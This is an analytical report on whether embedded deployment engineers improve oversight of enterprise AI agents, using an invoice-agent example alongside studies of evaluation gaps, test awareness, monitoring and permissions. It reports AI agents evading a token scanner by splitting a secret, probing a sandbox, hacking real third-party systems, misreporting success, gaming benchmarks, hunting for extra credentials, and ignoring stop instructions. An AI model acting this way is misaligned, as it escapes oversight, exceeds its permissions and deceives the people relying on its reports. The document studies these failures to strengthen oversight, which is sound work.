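# Embedded human deployment teams as an oversight layer for enterprise AI agents

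## Embedded deployment teams and the work they do

An embedded deployment team works inside a customer's organisation to configure, monitor and correct its AI agents. An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and uses tools, data and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks, which can include looking up records, sending messages and moving money. The team's members are typically software engineers, known in the industry as forward deployed engineers (FDEs). They usually work for the vendor, the company that sells the agent or its underlying model, but consultancies and customers also employ them.

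In mid-2026, four large vendors announced organisations for this work within two months of one another. They sell it mainly as a way to get value out of AI. Some advocates argue that engineers who work closely with an agent day to day also make the agent safer, because they can notice and correct misbehaviour that pre-release tests missed.

### An agent that handles supplier invoices

A wholesaler, for example, might buy an agent to process the invoices its suppliers send by email. For each invoice, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, finds the purchase order in the accounting system, compares the two and schedules the payment. If the payment exceeds €5,000 or no purchase order matches, the agent has to stop and ask a clerk.

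The AI model comes with none of this. Configuration turns a general model into the wholesaler's agent by giving it instructions, tools, data, permissions and approval rules. Here that means the written instruction to match every invoice, the link to the accounting system, the €5,000 limit, and the account under which the agent logs in. An agent whose account can only schedule payments can do much less harm than one whose account can also edit suppliers' bank details, even if both use the same model.

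Every run leaves a trace, the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Developers grade traces to find out where an agent went wrong, as OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes for users of its tools. A trace can still mislead someone who reads only the last line. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the wholesaler, the outcome is whether the right sum reached the right account.

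Here, misbehaviour means an action by the agent that breaks its instructions, exceeds what its users meant to allow, or misreports what it did. The invoice agent breaks its instructions if it pays a bill that has no purchase order. It exceeds what its users meant to allow if it splits an €8,000 invoice into two payments of €4,000 so that neither reaches the clerk, even though no instruction forbade this because nobody had anticipated it. It misreports what it did if it writes "matched to purchase order" in the ledger when the trace contains no lookup. Misreading a digit on a smudged scan is an ordinary error rather than misbehaviour. A clerk who finds a wrong amount may need the trace to tell which of these happened.

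A laboratory evaluation tests a model or agent before release, in conditions the tester has set up. The tester might give the invoice agent fifty invented invoices and a copy of the accounting system, then use a program to check which payments the agent scheduled. Because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next, testers repeat each task several times. The Anthropic guide notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A model maker's tests before release therefore cover the model in the maker's own set-up and cannot cover the wholesaler's limit, suppliers or account permissions, which do not exist yet.

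### An engagement step by step

The vendors describe roughly the same sequence of work, beginning with diagnosis. OpenAI (2026), announcing its subsidiary for such projects, the OpenAI Deployment Company, promises a "focused diagnostic" of where AI can create the most value. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a network of physician practices, where engineers would meet with clinicians and IT staff to learn how documentation, medical coding and insurers' authorisations take up the day. At the wholesaler, the engineers would watch the clerks and learn things that no manual contains, for instance that one supplier always bills a single order in two parts.

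The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows to start with. Most of the configuration happens in the next step, when the agents are connected to data and tools. On OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for running agents in companies, each agent can have its own identity, access limited to what its task requires, and a log of its actions. People still have to decide what access each task requires.

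The team then tests the agent. Nazarova (2026) reports in *Forward deployed engineers* that OpenAI's engineers agree on a set of tests with the customer and release the agent once it passes them. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a contractor that supplies such engineers, and so has a commercial interest in the practice, but the account rests on the vendors' published descriptions of the work. These tests are also laboratory evaluations, but the team can build them from the customer's own material, such as last year's real invoices instead of invented ones. An embedded team can therefore improve the tests as well as catch problems they miss, and a fair assessment has to credit it with both.

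Once the agent launches and starts handling real invoices, the team's work shifts to monitoring and correction. According to Microsoft's *Forward Deployed Engineer* advert, the job "doesn't end at launch", and the engineer stays accountable for monitoring. Automated monitors do part of this work. They are programs, often AI models themselves, that read traces and flag suspect ones for people to review. At Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, staff audit a sample of conversations and turn each mistake into a test that runs before every new release, according to Nazarova. If the wholesaler's team found the split payments, it could apply the €5,000 limit to each invoice instead of each payment and add the case to its tests.

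The last step is handover, when the team gives the customer's staff the system and the ability to run and change it. Amazon's description of how its cloud-computing arm, AWS, does this is the most detailed. The customer's engineers first observe, then build alongside the team, then operate the system alone. They keep runbooks (written operating procedures), architectural documentation and a store of company knowledge that the agents draw on. CIO Dive reports that AWS sends five or six engineers and works in 45-day sprints. AWS intends AI agents to keep supporting the customer after the engineers leave.

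The length of a deployment affects what the team can oversee. In a 45-day sprint, the wholesaler's team would see at most one quarter-end. Other vendors, such as Anthropic, speak of supporting customers over the long term. Embedded engineers also spend less time on site than the term suggests. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that Palantir, the software company where the role began, expected its engineers to spend about a quarter of their time on site, and that the healthcare company Commure estimated up to half. Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer* advert asks for 25 to 50 per cent travel. For much of the week, then, these engineers observe the agent remotely, through traces, dashboards and messages.

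### Who employs the team

The teams come from three kinds of employer. A vendor's engineers have the shortest path to the people who can change the model. In its *Forward Deployed Engineer* advert, OpenAI asks engineers to share field feedback that helps research and product staff understand where the models succeed and where they could improve. Anthropic asks for much the same and lists the post under "Sales".

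Outside integrators, firms that fit other companies' technology into a customer's systems, already lead this work for the world's largest enterprises, according to Anthropic, which names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among its partners. Deloitte also uses the job title, in its advert *Forward Deployed Engineer*. *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Caylent, a smaller firm that works closely with AWS and Anthropic, has 125 of these engineers. The distinction between vendor and integrator is becoming less clear, because AWS now builds teams with AWS credentials inside its consulting partners, according to Pinapala in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*.

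Customers can also employ the team themselves. AWS, acting as a user of AI, advertised for an integrator to work full time in one region's field engineering team. Private equity firms have also begun to place AI experts in the companies they own, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026).

Vendor and customer are not always cleanly separate parties, because the customer's owner may also hold a stake in the firm that sends the engineers. OpenAI controls the OpenAI Deployment Company, but private equity firms and consultancies, including McKinsey and Capgemini, also hold shares in it. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If one of those businesses becomes a customer, an engineer who finds a serious fault may have to report it to a company whose owner profits from the sale. It is not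 known how often this makes a difference.

### From Palantir to the AI vendors

The title "forward deployed engineer" dates from 2011, when Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, gave it to its existing solutions and integration engineers. Nazarova relays this account from Tom Hollands of the investment firm a16z. According to Orosz, these engineers were called "Deltas" internally and outnumbered the company's ordinary software engineers until 2016. One of them worked on the final assembly line at Airbus.

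AI vendors adopted the model on a large scale in 2026. On 4 May, Anthropic announced a services firm for mid-sized companies with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion in committed capital (Fortune, 2026). The firm launched in July as Ode (Dina, 2026), and by late August it had a senior engineering team of roughly 160 (Wall Street Journal, cited in Parekh, 2026). As of October, Anthropic reportedly planned a European counterpart with the investor Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin (Stanciuc, 2026).

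OpenAI followed on 11 May with the OpenAI Deployment Company, backed by more than $4 billion of initial investment. At the same time, it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase, of Northslope, a firm whose founders came from Palantir, takes the number into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. AWS announced its own organisation on 30 June, backed by $1 billion, and Amazon expects it to embed thousands of engineers. Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company two days later, with $2.5 billion and what it calls "6,000 industry and engineering experts".

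Together, these come to about $9 billion, but the total overstates the trend. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, points out that Frontier Company is not a separate company and that its 6,000 people include sales staff. It adds that Frontier Company looks like a makeover of Microsoft's existing consulting units and that the money may not be new. The Stack, a technology news site, calls the trend a "wildly successful rebrand" of professional services. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the private equity firms and AI companies behind the joint ventures are working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers.

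Job advertisements offer a second measure. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports data from the labour-market firm Lightcast showing that postings for these engineers between January and August 2026 were more than 1,000 per cent above the same months of 2025, while technology postings as a whole grew by 13 per cent. The growth started from a tiny base, and the job site Indeed had 643 such postings in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later, according to Business Insider figures repeated in Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). Postings also track a job title rather than the work done, so a firm that renames its consultants adds to the total without assigning any more people to work alongside agents.

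### The oversight claim

In their announcements, Microsoft says it wants customers to see a return on their AI investments, and Amazon says it builds its projects around shared goals and business results. OpenAI judges an engineer's success by adoption, effect on the customer's workflow, and test-based feedback that changes the company's plans for its products and models. Orosz notes that many start-ups send these engineers to win over customers who have not yet decided to buy. OpenAI does offer engineers who will help a customer "operationalize governance", and Anthropic's advert mentions high standards for safety and reliability, but none of the four vendors said at launch that it would count misbehaviour caught or prevented.

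In *How to make AI work in your enterprise through integration, not silos*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, Fitzpatrick makes the case for these teams as a form of oversight. Fitzpatrick is chief executive of Invisible Technologies, which sells AI services to companies. He argues that engineers who sit close to the work fix faults faster and fit the system to real conditions instead of idealised ones, and that "this proximity enables effective governance", with human oversight and verification as part of the workflow. Fitzpatrick also cites a KPMG survey in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it. This is a good reason to have someone check, but it is not evidence that embedded engineers do. The article's one worked example, a basketball team that turned game footage into scouting data, doesn't describe the engineers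 catching a fault.

No known study has compared similar agents with and without an embedded team. The claim can still be tested in parts because it combines four independent statements.

The team has to notice misbehaviour that laboratory evaluations missed. There is some reason to expect that it will, since the engineers can see the customer's real data and live traces. According to the Anthropic guide, monitoring live systems catches problems that artificial tests miss, though only after those problems have reached users. But an automated monitor has the same traces, and the wholesaler's clerks talk to the suppliers by telephone. The team's contribution is therefore the misbehaviour it notices that the monitor and the clerks would have missed.

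The team also has to understand what it sees. An engineer who does not know that two payments of €4,000 to one supplier belong to the same invoice will see nothing wrong with them. A clerk may also dismiss them, knowing that this supplier often bills in halves. Reading traces by hand is slow, and the same guide warns that it can lead to patchy coverage and tired reviewers.

Then the team has to correct the fault without causing another. Lowering the invoice agent's limit to €1,000 would stop most split payments, but it would also create so many requests that the clerk could start approving them without checking.

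Finally, the team has to report what it found to the customer's staff who will run the agent after handover, and to the vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault. Fixing a fault and reporting it are separate tasks. An engineer can repair the wholesaler's agent in an afternoon and tell nobody, which leaves every other buyer of that agent exposed. An engineer can also report a flaw in the model that no one on site can fix. The vendors ask for feedback from the field in their job adverts, but suggesting product improvements is a looser duty than reporting that an agent moved more money than it was allowed to.

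## What laboratory tests of an agent can miss

Laboratory tests can miss an agent's failures for four reasons. The tester may have run the agent in a different configuration from the customer's, or too few times for a rare failure to appear. The model may have detected the test and behaved differently because of it. Or the test may have been shorter and tidier than the real work. An embedded team can do a good deal about some of these gaps and very little about others.

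### A different configuration

It is hard to measure how much a customer's own set-up changes an agent's behaviour, because this requires running the same model in two settings and counting its misbehaviour in both. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made such a comparison in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, while trying to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT.

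One behaviour the researchers tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its live use and compared the results with what it had done originally. Only the software around the model differed, and that difference explained most of the largest forecasting errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

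OpenAI had built both environments and wanted them to match. A laboratory and a wholesaler's accounting system have much less in common, so the factor of 21 may not be an upper limit. The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. They caution that OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions over the same period. The finding still matters to a customer, because standing instructions are part of the configuration.

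Testers can also get their own set-up wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into third parties' real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The results therefore came from a set-up that the testers hadn't intended and that a customer wouldn't buy.

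### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose that the invoice agent misbehaves in 1 of every 2,000 runs, and that a tester runs it 500 times. If the runs are independent and p is the rate of misbehaviour, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here, that chance is about 22 per cent. If the wholesaler then puts 20,000 invoices a month through the agent, it will misbehave in about ten of them.

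A clean test still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the rate p at which all n runs would be clean only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 120 events a month at the wholesaler. A tester needs about 6,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the 1-in-2,000 failure.

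| Runs in the test | Chance of seeing a 1-in-2,000 failure | Highest rate a clean test leaves open | Monthly events at that rate, in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 0.6% | 120 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 0.15% | 30 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 10 |

These figures overstate what most tests show, because they are correct only if each run is a new case drawn from the agent's real work. Running fifty invented invoices ten times each produces 500 runs but tests only fifty situations. If the agent splits payments only when an invoice is slightly over the limit, and none of the fifty invoices is, repeating them will not reveal the splitting.

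Much larger samples can also miss failures, though only rarer ones. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 items from live use for new kinds of misbehaviour, and calculated that they could rule out only those more common than roughly 1 in 35,000. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

The rate of such incidents also depends on how the agent is configured. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few of those runs gave a model both a hacking task and an open connection, so four in 481 million understates how often incidents occur under those conditions.

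The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. A failure that is very rare across all of a model's work can therefore be common in one set-up. This is a good reason to test and watch an agent where it will work, although the evidence comes from security tests rather than a customer's office.

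Some misbehaviour is not rare. Zhang's study for the research organisation Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. A 500-run test on similar work would almost certainly include behaviour this frequent, so if a laboratory misses it, the cause is something other than sample size.

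### Models that recognise a test

The newest figure on test recognition comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. In 96 per cent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarking on a test in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases, and describes a later rise to 20.6 per cent. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend line, but recognition has clearly risen. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within months.

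How often a model recognises a test depends on how recognition is measured. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a finished run and asked whether it was a test, it answered yes for 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs from each group of conventional tests, and for 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. Unprompted mentions of being evaluated were much rarer, appearing in the model's written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A model may thus be able to identify nearly every test while seldom reasoning about being tested.

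AISI's 96 per cent figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 would misbehave in real tasks. Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that tests make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated at nearly the same rate either way, in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

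In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite for OpenAI. They compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and a correct purpose shifted it in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between evaluations and real use was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real use.

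Anthropic's own documents don't establish how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the follow-up to AISI's hacking incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

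A model can also spoil a test of its ability by recognizing the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

For a company that uses agents, the reverse mistake, taking a real situation for a simulated one, may be more dangerous. An invoice agent that took a real supplier for a fictional one would be putting real money at risk. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.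 It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

### Longer and messier work

Laboratory tests can miss problems because real work lasts longer than the tests do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest account of this. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured.

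In one case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole string. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The invoice agent's split payments work the same way, because each piece passes a check that the whole would fail. Every step would therefore pass a test that grades actions one at a time.

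In another case, the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results to a public website against the user's instructions. Earlier models had given up at that point. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a test can expose such persistence if it runs long enough.

A short test can miss unwanted actions that are much more likely to occur in a longer job. If each step independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unwanted action, a 20-step test has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 500-step job has about a 39 per cent chance. Real steps are not independent, and the risk in long runs may be higher than this estimate because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on.

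Real work also includes tasks that cannot be done as given, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order that doesn't exist. Test designers usually try to exclude impossible tasks, but AISI once included one by accident in a security test. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

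OpenAI's response shows how much a laboratory can fix after incidents like these. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and added a monitor that reads a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious case of the model getting round the safeguards.

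Of the evidence on laboratory tests, this comes closest to supporting the case for embedded teams, because observing the model in limited use revealed failures that the tests had missed. However, OpenAI does not say whether people or software noticed the failures first, and the users worked for the company that could retrain the model.

### What tests still tell a buyer

Laboratory evaluations are still informative. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without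 reporting the deletion.

Across the 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. An engineer at one customer's site typically works with one or two models on one set of tasks, and so could not produce such a comparison. The wholesaler can use this comparison before any engineer arrives.

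The ranking is more trustworthy than the individual percentages. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning the answers in training but doesn't stop them from recognising a test. Fable 5.2, at 4.1 per cent on the tracker, cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, and in 34 per cent on the single task described above. It still cheated least of the models tested on that benchmark. A buyer could reasonably prefer a model that does well on both, but a rate of 0.8 per cent in testing does not imply 160 incidents in 20,000 invoices.

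### Replaying real conversations through unreleased models

Laboratories are also making their tests more like real use. In OpenAI's method, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The researchers use the counts as a forecast of misbehaviour, which they compare with real use after the model is released.

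The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method nearly removed the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, against 5.38 per cent of the real ones. Where the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, did so in 7 of 13. The researchers also found that their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

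The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat a simple rule, which assumes that each misbehaviour stays as common as it was in the previous model. It did not do so for GPT-5.4, where the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate for 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a customer most needs a warning.

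These results mostly don't cover company agents. The ChatGPT data excluded the enterprise version, conversations with file attachments, and traffic through the API, which firms use to connect a model to their own software. An agent that opens invoices attached to emails would be excluded for at least one of these reasons and probably two.

Agents are also harder to simulate, because their next step depends on what a tool returns, and nobody wants an unreleased model to make real payments in a test. For coding agents, the researchers had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI's own staff. At first, an AI judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run,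 the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. However, code is unusually easy to copy and run in isolation, unlike a bank or a supplier who answers the telephone.

Outsiders can do less of this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

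### Which gaps a person on site could close

Without direct studies, one can only infer the answer from how the gaps arise.

Of the things laboratory tests miss, an on-site engineer can do the most about configuration, because the customer's real configuration exists only there. The customer also has data that outside evaluators lack. Before the wholesaler moves to a new version of the model, its team could run last month's invoices through that version, using a copy of the accounting system, and compare the resulting payments with the ones made last month. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model or a manager rewrote the instructions.

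When an agent's work is long and messy, an engineer can follow a job from an email to the bank statement, see that two harmless payments add up to a forbidden one, and stop the agent. Removing the model's tendency to look for ways around a block takes further training, which usually only the model's developer can provide. OpenAI could do both with its long-running model because it had developed the model and was also using it.

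Engineers on site cannot stop a model from recognising tests, but they get better evidence of its conduct than a laboratory provides, because real work rarely looks like a test to the model. A pilot with invented suppliers would lose that advantage. Engineers also cannot tell from a clean trace whether the agent would have acted differently had it believed that nobody was checking. Adding a line to the instructions to say that the suppliers are real is easy, but the behaviour that Järviniemi and colleagues observed gives little reason to rely on it.

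An additional human reviewer helps least with rare failures. If the agent misbehaves in 1 of 2,000 runs and an engineer reads 200 randomly chosen traces a month, the chance that any of them contains the failure is under 10 per cent. An automated monitor could read all 20,000 of the month's runs, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen at the wholesaler about once every four years. Across a hundred customers of the same size it would happen about twice a month, but each site's engineer would see at most a single odd payment, so only someone who collects reports from many sites could recognise the pattern.

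## How configuration on site prevents or causes misbehaviour

An embedded team controls seven main settings: the agent's instructions, its tools, its credentials, its spending and deletion limits, the points where a person must approve an action, the logs, and the tests built from the customer's own cases. Choosing these settings well can make some misbehaviour impossible, but a bad choice can give an agent the means to do serious harm, as when coding agents deleted two companies' databases in July 2025 and April 2026.

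### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction is text that the model reads along with the rest of its input, such as the task, the supplier's email and any error messages. The model usually follows it, but nothing forces it to. A permission works outside the model. If the invoice agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, the accounting system checks whether the agent's account has the right to edit suppliers and, if it doesn't, refuses the change. The system refuses even if the model misread its instructions, lost track of them or never received them.

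*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop. If its account had been able to read mail but not delete it, the agent's attempts to delete messages would only have produced errors.

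Instructions are still necessary because permissions can't make fine distinctions. The accounting system can block an edit, but it has no rule for telling a legitimate part-payment from an invoice the agent has split to avoid the clerk. Someone has to explain the difference in the instructions, and the model has to apply it. Models do this least reliably in long runs, where OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions.

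### Tools, credentials and limits

An agent's tools determine what it can attempt, and its credentials determine which requests other systems accept. If an invoice agent has a tool for scheduling payments but none for editing supplier records, it should be unable to edit them. The restriction fails if the agent also has a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, that can send the request to edit them.

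Restricting a credential fails in a similar way when the agent can reach a stronger one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of the coding agent. In one, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other authentication tokens instead of asking for permission. An engineer who checked only the agent's own account would have found nothing wrong, so the team has to check every credential the agent's computer can read.

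Spending and deletion limits reduce the damage from actions the agent is permitted to take. The wholesaler's €5,000 limit failed because it applied to each payment instead of each invoice. A cap on total daily payments would be less precise, but it would also limit the damage from misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The usual limit on deletions is a delay. Railway, which hosts other firms' software and data, keeps deleted storage for 48 hours so that customers can change their minds. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, meirelon reported that deletions were not working and had kept repeating the command. The deletions had worked, but the storage was still within its 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete.

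### Approval points

An approval point makes the agent wait until a person agrees to an action, so it works only if the person pays attention. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers caught the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, though the programmer Simon Willison points out that this still lets 11 per cent through.

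Anthropic offers that automated check as part of its product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a clerk who has to answer for the wholesaler's money might do better. But the decline over a session fits what users report about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default.

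In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that users pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

Rules set in advance can spare people some of these questions, but only if they allow or block actions without asking. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then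 approved many of the actions they were asked about, including 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

The team therefore has to decide which actions are worth an interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing this decision on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every step of a long run. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers that applies this idea. Depending on the type of situation, the agent can make suggestions, act after approval, or act alone within a set of pre-authorised, reversible actions. Irreversible actions go to a human dispatcher. The prototype relies on its configuration alone to ensure this, so one wrong entry could remove the safeguard, because the independent layer of safety rules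 in the design has not been built.

### Logs and tests from the customer's own cases

Without a log, the team cannot find out what an agent did, although a log does not itself prevent misbehaviour. A log that contains only the agent's own description of its work is of little use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6 per cent of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task, were doing. The wholesaler's log should include the accounting system's response to each payment and be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

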